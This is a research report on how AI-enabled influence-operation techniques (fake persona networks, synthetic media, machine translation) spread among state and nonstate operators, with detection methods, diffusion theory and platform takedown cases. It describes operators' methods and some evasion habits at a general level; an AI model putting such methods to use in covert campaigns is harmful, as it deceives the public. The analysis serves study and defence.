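# How AI-enabled influence tactics spread among state and nonstate actors

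## Influence operations and the three techniques followed here

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state broadcasters, marketing firms, political parties, exile movements, armed groups and individuals all run them, now mostly online. In this report, "operators" are the people who run an operation, and the "sponsor" is whoever orders or pays for it. Operators invent a few people or news outlets, publish material under their names, and try to convince readers that they are real. This used to require a large staff, but generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, now does part of the work. Operators who have little else in common use it in much the same ways.

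Three of those uses recur often. A persona network is a set of fake identities, run together, that pose as unconnected people or outlets. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered by AI, including cloned voices and artificial presenters. In translation and rewriting, a language model (AI that produces text) turns existing material into another language, style or political slant. A new operator can copy, buy or be taught any of these techniques, or can arrive at one by separately picking up the same tool as another operator.

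### Propaganda, campaigning and fraud

Concealment separates an influence operation from open propaganda, though definitions differ on how strictly to apply the test. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) includes only deceptive attempts that hide the identity or intentions of the people behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which operations "typically" conceal their origin. (OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Anthropic makes the Claude models.) The difference matters most for state media. When the Russian state broadcaster RT airs the Kremlin's line under its own logo, viewers can know whose line it is, so the stricter definition excludes it. Both definitions include the same story when it reappears on a channel that poses as a local commentator, because somebody has laundered it, or passed it through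 another outlet to hide its origin.

A political party that advertises and canvasses under its own name is campaigning, even when it misleads people. If it pays staff to pose as undecided voters, it is running an influence operation. Undisclosed payments to real influencers fall between the two, because the influencers speak as themselves and only the payment is hidden.

Fraud uses many of the same fake accounts as influence operations, but to make money, and the two can look alike from outside. Jacob Wallis, an analyst, described one case in a 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection. Entrepreneurs in Veles, in what is now North Macedonia, built Facebook groups and websites about the 2016 US election and earned advertising money from the clicks that the political content drew.

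Whether content is false is a poor test of whether it belongs to an influence operation. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook (now Meta), pointed out that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters posted it. Real supporters often join in, and *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes the difficulty of telling an orchestrated operation from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd.

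### The vocabulary of the reports

Social media companies and governments count slightly different things as influence operations. Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines as particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has dropped that condition, so a network with no political aim could now qualify, and counts from before and after the change are not quite comparable. The current policy also no longer has a separate category for operations attributable to a government.

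The European Union prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), defines FIMI as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and may be carried out by state or nonstate actors or their proxies. FIMI is broader than an influence operation in the strict sense, because the EEAS also counts official and state-controlled channels that operate under their own names.

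Analysts borrow the phrase "tactics, techniques and procedures" from cybersecurity. In the EEAS glossary, tactics are the operational goals, techniques are the actions taken to reach them, and procedures are specific combinations of techniques, which may be unique to one actor. Creating fake journalists is a technique. Registering seventy news sites in ten weeks, pairing each with an account on X and signing the articles with invented names comes closer to a procedure. A shared procedure is better evidence of a connection between two operators than a shared technique, which they may have adopted independently.

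### From sponsor to audience

The EEAS describes the production chain in layers: sponsors who plan and pay, intermediaries who turn the plan into tasks, a technical layer of websites and accounts, and the content that people see. Suppose an energy ministry wants the public in a neighbouring country to accept a dam upriver. It gives money to a foundation, which hires a communications firm. The firm's staff choose their targets and draft talking points. They register web domains, rent servers, and buy phone numbers to open accounts. They produce posts, articles and videos, which the accounts publish and repost, and some of this may reach people downriver. The firm then writes a report for its client.

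No outsider sees every stage of an influence operation. Anthropic notes that an AI developer may detect an operation while it is being built but loses track of it once the content is published, while a social media company usually notices it only after the posts are circulating. Both may be unable to see the contract between the foundation and the firm.

Operators use AI at other stages of this chain besides writing. Anthropic's investigators found operators using Claude for doctrine manuals, target databases and scoring sheets that ranked an operation's own staff. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins, help format worksheets and edit their work reports. Operators may also use models from different suppliers at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

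### What AI replaces in each technique

The EEAS recorded AI use in 147 of the 540 incidents it detected in 2025, up from 41 the year before. Its monitoring does not cover every region or language, so these figures show a rise only among the incidents it detected. The role of AI in such incidents varies by technique.

People once ran networks of fake personas manually, giving each persona a face, a biography and a steady supply of remarks in character. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) lists troll farms, which are offices where staff run fake accounts by hand, and paid engagement as the manual counterparts of automated bots. Image generators took over the faces early on, producing photographs of people who never existed, and language models now write the remarks. One operator in Kenya chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude write political tweets in batches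 of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment.

Using a language model to write posts also weakens an old method of detection, because the model can word every post differently. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, observed that investigators frequently discovered campaigns because the accounts pasted identical text.

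Accounts remain a bottleneck because language models cannot supply the SIM cards used to register them. Operators either create accounts or buy them. In 2019 Wallis and colleagues studied Twitter accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support and then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. They hypothesized that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought the accounts on the market. That market is large. According to the EEAS, European police dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts in 2025.

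Synthetic media can replace the presenter, the voice actor and the picture editor. A video of a newsreader used to need a person to read the script on camera, somewhere to film and somebody to edit the footage. With a commercial avatar service, an operator types the script and receives a video of a talking figure, though a human still decides what the figure should say. Voice cloning imitates a particular real person, and the EEAS saw operators move to it from generic AI voiceovers in 2025. The results have often been poor. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, describes stiff presenters whose lips and bodies move out of sync. That judgement rests on operations documented up to 2025, and the tools have kept improving.

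Language models now do the translation and rewriting that once required a translator and a sub-editor. Before these models, an operator who wanted to address Brazilians needed someone who wrote convincing Portuguese. Goldstein and colleagues identified weak linguistic and cultural knowledge as one of the limits that models might remove. A French advertising agency's network shows the scale now possible. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and some were the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different readers. Rewriting can also hide a story's origin by removing the name of the state news agency it came from.

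Machine translation still leaves traces. A supposed think tank promoted from Russia published an article on Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that coalition the "traffic light", but a German or English writer would not use the Russian word for it. OpenAI took the word as a sign that the text had been machine-translated from a Slavic original.

### Who runs the operations

State agencies include intelligence services, ministries and less obvious bodies, such as the Iranian culture ministry's organisation for cultural relations abroad. State media already have newsrooms and an audience, so AI mostly speeds up their existing editing work. Contractors run influence operations for paying clients, a business called influence-as-a-service, often alongside ordinary marketing. Political parties may use their own staff, hire a firm or benefit from volunteers who act without being asked.

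The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, has television and radio outlets, and Anthropic linked staff from its political wing's media to an AI-assisted operation. Russia's Wagner mercenary force created and funded a radio station in the Central African Republic in 2017. The person behind the Kenyan tweets acted alone and used the same template to promote retail brands.

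These actors are hard to sort into state and nonstate, partly because sponsors want to hide their role. Outsourcing gives a government plausible deniability and complicates attribution, the judgement that a named person, firm or government is behind an operation. Organisations also change hands. Anthropic's report says Wagner's influence branch is assessed to have come under Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023, so the same office could count as nonstate one year and state the next.

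Some operations serve a party or state without any visible order from it. In Bangladesh one man automated fake news in favour of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for it. He may have acted out of conviction or worked for an undisclosed client. Such uncertainty is common. Of the roughly 3,000 channels the EEAS encountered most often in 2025, 9.5% were official or state-controlled and 90.5% were covert. Most of the covert channels, 86% of the whole sample, were classed only as "state-aligned", a group the EEAS leaves unattributed. An operation may therefore be labelled nonstate only because nobody has found out who paid for it.

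### Actor, behaviour, content

François proposed separating such questions into an "ABC" of actors, behaviour and content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides their identity and intent. Behaviour covers the methods that make a few people look like many, from bots to troll farms. Content is what the posts say or show. She noticed that American public debate focused on who was a Russian troll, while technology companies policed behaviour and governments tried to regulate content. Anyone can inspect content, but the platforms know far more than outsiders about actors and behaviour.

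Here, a technique spreads when a new actor engages in the same behaviour. The content may have nothing in common, so two operations with opposite politics can be part of the same technique's spread.

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues used the framework to set out how language models might change influence operations. They expected more numerous and varied actors, a larger role for hired firms, behaviour that was cheaper to scale, and content that was more persuasive and harder to discover. Nearly three years later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed documented operations under the same headings and found that speed and scale had risen, but quality and reach mostly had not. Other researchers have proposed extending the framework. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* adds distribution, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect.

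### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, classifies influence operations by how far their content spreads beyond the community where it started. A community here means like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

| Category | How far the content has travelled |
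|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or others with a large following repeat it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a credible risk of doing so; the 2020 version also includes calls for violence |

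The invented dam campaign might start in Category One, with forty fake farmers on X praising the dam in clips seen by people who already support it. It reaches Category Two when the firm posts the same clips on Facebook and TikTok, where only dam supporters watch them. It reaches Category Three when a fishing group on Facebook and a students' circle on TikTok begin sharing the clips too. It moves to Category Four when a national newspaper quotes one of the farmers as a real person, and to Category Five when a presidential candidate tells the farmer's story at a rally.

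Operations seldom move up the scale step by step. Nimmo's later essay for the Carnegie Endowment advises rating individual moments, because a campaign that nobody notices for years can jump from Two to Five in a day if a politician picks up one item. He also insists that the scale measures potential impact; an audience that saw the farmer's story may not have believed it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence more strictly, as a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. Hardly any public reports on operations attempt that comparison.

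*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek virality but misses those that build relationships or settle into a community. For example, the Iranian exile operation used AI to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic rated it Category Two, but that low rating gives little indication of how such a conversation could affect the contact.

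Ratings by different assessors also need to be read with some care. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience beyond the accounts that carried them. That looks closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

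## How a technique passes between operators, and how to tell

In the invented dam campaign, a communications firm ran forty fake farmers on X. If a mining company on another continent runs forty fake fishermen a year later, also with AI-generated faces and posts from a language model, the technique has spread. The mining company may have hired the same firm or one of its former employees, or its staff may never have heard of the dam. Investigators usually see only the fake fishermen and have to infer how the technique got there.

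### Six routes and the traces they leave

The simplest explanation for a shared technique is that both operators adopted the same public tool independently. If so, they should have little in common beyond the marks the tool leaves on its output. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a network of news sites, very likely based in China. One site's source code contained an image address that pointed to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Another pro-China operation used artificial newsreaders that almost certainly came from Synthesia, a British company. Such traces identify a supplier with many ordinary customers, so they don't help establish who learned from whom. Timing helps a little, because independent adoptions should cluster after a tool's release or a price cut.

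An operator can also imitate a campaign that somebody else has exposed. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz 2010), a study of how suicide bombing spread among terrorist groups, calls this indirect diffusion. In one example, reports of a suicide vest created by the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka inspired similar tactics by Hamas. An imitator knows only what became public, so if a newspaper described the farmers' biographies but never saw the spreadsheet that scheduled their posts, the fishermen should have similar biographies and a different schedule. Copied mistakes are even better evidence. If the newspaper wrongly reported that every farmer had a dead brother, and every fisherman does have one, somebody at the mining company probably read the article.

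When an operator buys a technique from a vendor, the sale leaves contracts and invoices, but outsiders seldom see them. They may instead see several clients with unrelated politics using the same servers and page templates, with the same faults, and all changing on the same day when the vendor updates its product. The clients need not know about each other. Influence-as-a-service firms are the obvious vendors. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that AI developers would probably give marketing firms access to their models because such firms also have legitimate uses for them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue linked Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates real news sites, to a Moscow marketing company called Argon Labs. That is evidence of outsourcing, but to show that a technique spread by purchase, investigators would also need to find a second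 client that got it from the same company.

Some knowledge passes only from person to person. Before the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but Osama bin Laden still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah's experience, despite the groups' theological differences. Horowitz calls this direct diffusion. The operatives went for tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down and learn by working with somebody who has it. In a persona network, tacit knowledge might include a sense of how long a fake account should post about football before it mentions politics. Training and staff movement leave travel records, payrolls, course slides and CVs, none of which a social media company normally sees. Online, the best clue may be shared working habits, such as the same private jargon or odd order of steps.

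When a sponsor instructs a proxy to use a technique, there should be orders, target lists and progress reports. Several proxies may start using it in the same week and drop it together when the sponsor changes its mind. The direction of payment helps distinguish instruction from purchase, because a proxy usually receives money from its sponsor, while a customer pays the vendor.

Finally, operators may reuse software or instruction files, the written rules that tell a language model what to produce. Copies keep the original's mistakes and quirks, such as a misspelt variable name, two contradictory rules, or a reference to a country that the new operator has no interest in. The instruction list of CopyCop, a Russian network of imitation news sites, has leaked, and its operators sometimes published their prompts inside articles by mistake. A shared file is strong evidence of a common origin,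 but the second operator could have bought it from a vendor, obtained it through a departing employee, or found it in a leak.

### Weighing a match

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to compare these explanations. Two operators have a shared source if one passed material to the other, or if both received it from the same vendor, sponsor or employee. Copying from something public does not count. Investigators start with the odds of a shared source, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if there is a shared source divided by its probability if there isn't. The numbers below are invented.

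Suppose the investigators begin with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) that the dam firm and the mining company share a source. They then learn that both used the same popular chatbot. If 60% of operators use that chatbot whether or not they share a source, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 60, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4.

Next, they obtain the instructions that each operator gave the chatbot. Both sets have the same thirty rules in the same strange order, with the same spelling mistake. Suppose the chance of such a match is 50% if the operators had a shared source, since operators often edit their files, and 0.1% if they didn't. The match is then 500 times more likely with a shared source. This raises the odds of a shared source from 1:4 to 125:1, a probability of just over 99%.

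That result depends heavily on the 0.1% chance of a match without a shared source. If the list had been online for months, a stranger could have copied it, and that chance might be 5%. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 10 and the final odds to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. Two strangers may also get similar wording if they each ask a chatbot to draft the instruction list. Investigators could estimate how often this happens by making the same request a few hundred times and counting the matches.

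The starting odds matter too. An analyst who compares every pair among 100 operations makes 4,950 comparisons, so a coincidence with a 0.1% chance per pair should turn up about five times. Starting odds of 1 to 4 would be far too high for a pair found this way. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the same match gives odds of only about 5 to 1. The analyst also cannot multiply the odds again for each of the thirty matching rules, because copying one file would produce all thirty at once.

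Odds as high as 125 to 1 would not establish that the mining company learned from the dam firm. The dam firm might have learned from the mining company, or both might have bought the list from someone else. Dated drafts or an invoice would help settle which happened.

### How governments learn from one another

A branch of political science studies authoritarian learning, or how rulers pick up methods of keeping power from their own experience and from other governments. Early work often inferred learning when a government adopted a measure soon after a neighbour had done something similar, but governments responding separately to the same pressures would produce the same sequence. Meetings, joint exercises and internal files are better evidence, but governments have good reason to hide them. Hall (2023), in *The Authoritarian International*, describes a 2012 trip to Algiers by Nikolai Patrushev,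 the head of Russia's Security Council, after Algeria had contained its Arab Spring protests. The only officially stated purpose was to discuss developments in the Middle East with his Algerian counterpart, but Hall interprets the visit as a fact-finding mission.

*Information Bedlam* (2021), a report by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a research organisation in Washington, concluded that China had copied Russian tactics during the COVID-19 pandemic and was spreading disinformation worldwide for the first time, though less skilfully than Russia. CEPA knew that the two countries' state media had agreements to collaborate and that each side had at times amplified the other's stories, but it did not consider this sufficient evidence of strategic coordination.

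Later that year Dubow, Lucas and Morris (2021) returned to the subject for CEPA in *Jabbed in the Back*, with a larger dataset of 144,207 English-language articles and posts published between March 2020 and March 2021 by Russian and Chinese state media, government sources and embassies. They used software to sort the texts by topic and score their emotional tone. According to Dettmer's (2021) summary of the findings in *Amid Pandemic, Russian Disinformation With Chinese Characteristics*, Beijing largely began by copying Russian narratives, tools and techniques, and the two countries later learned from each other. There was little evidence of explicit cooperation.

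The study also found that China was following the Russian example less closely than researchers had believed early in the pandemic. Chinese outlets and officials kept to a consistent story, while Russian outlets contradicted one another and made separate appeals to left-wing and right-wing audiences. The researchers also thought Russia was becoming more like China in its tighter control of information and its media partnerships in developing countries.

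The collection contained what the two governments published openly, so it could reveal similar stories but was unlikely to reveal a training course or a shared contractor. The absence of visible cooperation is therefore weak evidence that none took place. The claim of copying rests mostly on resemblance and timing, which are consistent with imitation but also with two governments reacting separately to the same crisis. A more recent CEPA report has not resolved the matter. It describes synchronisation and coincidence as hard to tell apart, but elsewhere calls the similar messaging "certainly more than a mere coincidence". It finds no clear evidence of active collusion.

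CEPA's 2021 study described the sharing of talent between state media as an underexplored threat and noted that both countries increasingly used the same commentators and influencers. People who have worked for both sides could carry techniques from one to the other without any agreement between the governments.

### Who is able to adopt

An operator can know about a technique without being able to use it. Diffusion research is the study of how new practices spread through a population. Political economists who apply it to government policy usually say that governments adopt policies because they are competing with rivals, learning from results, or emulating others. Horowitz observed that these economists tend to assume a government can carry out any policy it chooses. This is often untrue in military affairs, and he proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why.

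The theory has two main variables. Financial intensity is the resources an organisation must mobilise to adopt an innovation. Organisational capital is the organisation's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both. The Royal Navy invented them but at first saw them mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

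Suicide bombing is cheap but organisationally difficult to adopt. An often-quoted estimate puts the cost of a bomb at $150, but a group has to recruit and train people differently and accept that it will lose them. Horowitz examined terrorist groups active from 1968 to 2006, including those that never adopted the tactic, and found that links to other groups affected which ones did. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt it, and the probability fell sharply with age. Established organisations such as the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes to the disruption it would have caused to how they already operated.

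Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the same case in *The spread of military innovations* and found that it no longer supported the theory once they had corrected problems in the research design. They argue that an explanation must include tactical incentives, in this case the need to overcome a technologically superior enemy. They also objected to Horowitz's use of a group's age to measure its flexibility, and defended size as a better measure in an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF. Their criticism matters here because a cheap tactic that is hard to organise is the closest precedent in this literature for a cheap AI tool.

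### The theory and a cheap subscription

An ordinary chatbot subscription costs tens of dollars a month, so the price should stop almost nobody. Horowitz partly anticipated this in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he argued that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones, as railways did in the nineteenth century. He noted that training an advanced AI system takes expensive hardware, but running it takes far less. If companies in most countries could not obtain the hardware, he expected AI to spread only through deliberate means such as trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Subscriptions have made that barrier much less important for influence operations, because the developer pays for the hardware and rents out the finished model.

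That leaves organisational change, which depends on how the operator uses the model. Giving a chatbot to the writers at a troll farm changes little, because everyone keeps their job and the head of the writing section stays in charge. This resembles Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage, which Horowitz considered relatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten high-status specialists. If both barriers are low, adoption-capacity theory implies that nearly every operator should adopt quickly. The theory fits such cases, but they leave little variation between operators for it to explain.

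Horowitz's account is more useful for ambitious applications. Suppose an agency could replace its writing section with software that runs a persona network from end to end. The section's managers would have good reason to object, while a new firm with six employees would have no such section to abolish. The new firm should therefore adopt the software first, according to Horowitz's account. An explanation based on incentives could predict the opposite, since an old intelligence service that needs to address foreigners in twenty languages may gain more from the software than the firm does. Comparing when such services and firms adopted the same system would be a reasonable way to test the two explanations.

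The two variables also don't cover whether a developer allows an operator to use its model. Goldstein and colleagues noted that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can track its use and restrict access. An operator with enough money and a flexible staff may therefore still lose its account. Developers don't have this control over open-weight models, which run without their knowledge. Operators also still have to pay for accounts, so a technique that is cheap to try may be expensive to use at scale.

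Nobody can yet repeat Horowitz's test for AI-enabled influence operations, because it requires a list of operators who did not adopt AI. Public reports mostly describe those who did and were caught. The EEAS figures for 2025 include 393 incidents with no recorded use of AI, but they count incidents rather than operators, and some of those incidents may have involved AI that nobody noticed.

### The forecast of January 2023

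Goldstein and colleagues wrote their forecast before most of the publicly documented cases became known. They drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts and a survey of the models known by September 2022, and they considered text but not images or video. They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but much less sure how operators would apply them. They described seven possible changes, and the last column below lists evidence that could help check each one.

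| Part | Expected change | Reason given | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Lower costs attract newcomers | Operators with no earlier history of influence operations |
| Actors | Hired firms become more important | Firms that automate writing gain an advantage | The share of operations run by contractors over time |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow larger | Automated text makes them easier to scale | Output per operator before and after adoption |
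| Behaviour | Existing methods become more efficient | Expensive work, such as testing messages across platforms, gets cheaper | Operators' budgets and work records |
| Behaviour | New tactics appear | Models can generate personal replies in real time | Cases such as one-on-one persuasion by chatbot |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models make up for poor knowledge of the audience's language and culture | Experiments with readers |
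| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Models can word every message differently | Checks that do not rely on finding repeated text |

Of the first two changes, cheap public tools should bring in newcomers who each adopt a technique independently, and hired firms should spread techniques by selling them.

Some evidence already supported the forecast. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not distinguish them from comments by people. Later a researcher adapted a freely available model to imitate users of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. These cases proved that one person could do the work, but not how many political operators would want to.

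Goldstein and colleagues also left open whether propagandists would build specialised models or use general ones, whether governments and industries would develop norms against using models for propaganda, and when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. OpenAI had largely answered the last question by releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about six weeks before the paper came out.

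The forecast is harder to check than the table suggests. Most of the changes are hedged with "may", and none has a number or a date, so a single new operator would satisfy the first. The prediction about discovery creates a more serious problem, because if language models do help careful operators stay hidden, clumsy operations will make up a growing share of those that investigators find. Someone reviewing known cases could then conclude that AI-written propaganda is poor and easy to spot, even if the forecast was right.

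## Social media takedowns and the spread of fake persona networks

Social media companies sometimes publish takedown reports when they remove accounts for running an influence operation. Meta has done this since 2017, and its reports are among the longest-running public records of persona networks. These reports can show that a particular operator was using a technique by a particular date, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other operators were using it or where any of them learned it.

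### How a platform finds a network

Suppose X receives a complaint about one of the forty fake farmers praising the dam. An investigator checks the registration records and finds that somebody opened this account and eleven others from the same device within fifteen minutes. All twelve log in through one rented server and post on the hour. Three have published the same sentence about irrigation, with the same typing error. The investigator then looks for other accounts that have used the server, and repeats the search for each new account until no more turn up.

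Each of these signals has innocent explanations. Students in one dormitory share an internet address, and real campaigners paste the same slogan. But it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a dozen accounts that share a device, a server, a birthday and a typing error. Outsiders can see the repeated sentence and usually the creation dates, but only the company can see the device and the logins.

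Real networks leave similar traces. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that posted identical messages in rapid succession. Russian operators targeting Hungary renamed a group of dormant Facebook Pages simultaneously, just before their campaign began. Other operators try to avoid such mistakes. One Iranian network used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real internet address, so that its accounts shared little infrastructure.

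Many investigations start with a tip. Meta found a fake think tank run from Russia, the "International Burke Institute", after OpenAI shared information about it. According to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Google's analysts supplied the tip about another network.

This investigative work is separate from the automatic removal of fake accounts, which happens on a much larger scale. Meta told Canadian legislators that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in one year, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Almost none of those accounts appear in takedown reports.

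### What the company keeps to itself

Meta's entry on the Burke Institute is fairly typical. Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. The Pages had about 200 followers, and the operators had spent around $6,400 on ads, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta describes the invented people, names the other platforms they used, and publishes technical details that other investigators can search for. It attributes the network to "actors in Russia" but doesn't name a person, firm or agency.

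The entry does not include the login records behind that attribution, the complete posts, or the number of people who saw them. Companies have good reason to withhold some of this, because operators who learn which signal exposed their network will avoid it next time. Twitter used to release far more of the content. In October 2018 it published 2.9 million English-language tweets from 3,841 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* notes that Twitter did not disclose why it suspected particular accounts.

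Data releases let outsiders test a company's conclusions. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls doing this at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Twitter's technical signals might strongly suggest that people in China were running a network without showing that the Chinese government directed them. Researchers could follow the same personas onto other platforms, where the evidence did not always support the company's conclusions.

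### Faces of people who never existed

The first AI technique to spread widely among persona networks was the generated profile photograph. Operators made these pictures with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and estimates which are real. After each round, the training software adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. The generator produces noise at first, but eventually its faces are hard to tell from real photographs. Each new list of random numbers then produces a new face.

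Popular face generators were trained on portraits that software had rotated, scaled and cropped to put the eyes at fixed points in the frame, so the faces they produced had eyes at those points too. Nobody would notice this in a single profile picture, but if an investigator overlays forty of them, the eyes stay sharp while the hair and background blur. With forty ordinary holiday photos, the eyes would blur too. The check works best on groups of accounts, since a real portrait can match by chance, and an operator can defeat it by cropping or tilting each picture.

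GANs date from 2014, but investigators first reported their large-scale use in an influence operation in December 2019. That month, Facebook removed a network promoting The Beauty of Life, or TheBL, an outlet Facebook linked to Epoch Media Group. The group's newspaper, The Epoch Times, denied any connection, according to Eloti Designs' *Facebook and Twitter shutter pro-Trump network reaching 55 million accounts*. The network included 610 Facebook accounts and 156 groups, according to a count reproduced by HITB, a security news site.

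DFRLab (2019), the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, examined part of the network with Graphika and found generated faces on dozens of accounts. Other accounts used photographs taken from elsewhere online, sometimes of the wrong sex for the persona. The faces did not hide the operators' other habits, which included opening some accounts in batches a few minutes apart and scheduling posts with a commercial tool called Postcron. According to East Idaho News' *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, the researchers could not tell whether the operators had generated the faces themselves or taken them from public websites.

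Operators with very different politics were using such faces within three years. In late 2021 a Belarusian network used them for invented journalists and activists who criticised Poland, according to a Meta statement reproduced by Hack Liberty. Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes an Iranian network that used them to pose as locals in England and Scotland. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes an American network that used them to pose as locals in Central Asia and the Middle East, and links it to individuals associated with the US military.

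More than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed from January to November 2022 had accounts with profile pictures that were probably GAN-generated, according to *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022). The figure is a share of networks, so it could include a network with three generated faces among hundreds of accounts.

The operators probably did not learn the technique from one another, since by then anyone could download a generated face in seconds. OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) reported that websites offered them free or for a small fee. In LAist's article of the same title, Nimmo explained that the faces appealed to operators because a person who doesn't exist cannot complain about a stolen photograph, and a search for the original picture finds nothing. That may have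 helped against outside investigators, but not against Meta, which looked for suspicious behaviour whatever the photographs showed. Evidently, a technique can become popular because operators expect it to work, even where it doesn't.

### From profile picture to complete persona

Generated profile pictures remain common, but operators have mostly stopped using GAN portraits, in which the eyes always sit in the same position. Newer image generators can show one invented person in different poses and places. Operators combine these pictures with generated text and video to make what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas". The Burke Institute's supposed analysts and former officials had portraits and matching videos in which they spoke to the camera. Its operators also uploaded research papers by fictitious authors to real academic hosting sites.

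Some newer operations use automation. An Israeli commercial operation connected its accounts to an AI company's software interface and mass-produced comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. Clusters of crude fake accounts posted these comments to make the operation's main accounts look popular, a method the operators called "Mother-Child".

Meta identified generative AI in every network it described in August 2026. By its own count, more than two-thirds of networks already used AI-generated profile pictures in 2022, although Meta contrasts its 2026 finding with a time when AI was an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. Some of the 2026 networks used AI for little more than profile pictures, so the more important change since 2022 is in how much of a persona operators generate with AI.

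Both state-linked and commercial operations made AI videos, and Meta infers from this that the capability is spreading. It is spreading in the sense that new operators have it, but they could all have subscribed to similar video tools independently.

The same report contains stronger evidence of connections between operators. ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organisation, outsourced work to a contractor that the Doppelgänger operation also used. Both sent visitors through chains of web addresses that disguised the destination. A network run from France and Spain shared advertisements with known Russian operations while those operations were still running them. Another Russian network involved people whom investigators had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023. Meta thinks the Israeli operation used its methods for several clients. In Mexico,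 Meta had earlier found one network working for two rivals for the same elected post.

Meta has not published evidence that traces a specific AI technique along any of these connections.

### A search for coordination between states

Twitter's data releases allowed researchers to look for contact between different governments' operations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, combined the records of 23 operations, with 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets. They mapped the retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts, then picked out those that connected accounts Twitter had attributed to different states.

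Researchers found links between the influence operations of 13 states, counting Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as one. Cuban and Venezuelan accounts interacted 6,469 times. Iranian accounts repeatedly retweeted Russian ones, including an Internet Research Agency account that posed as Tennessee Republicans. In seven of the eleven states with enough data, cross-border interactions drew more likes on average than interactions within the state's own operation, and in five the difference was statistically significant. The averages were tiny, though, such as 0.035 and 0.016 likes for China.

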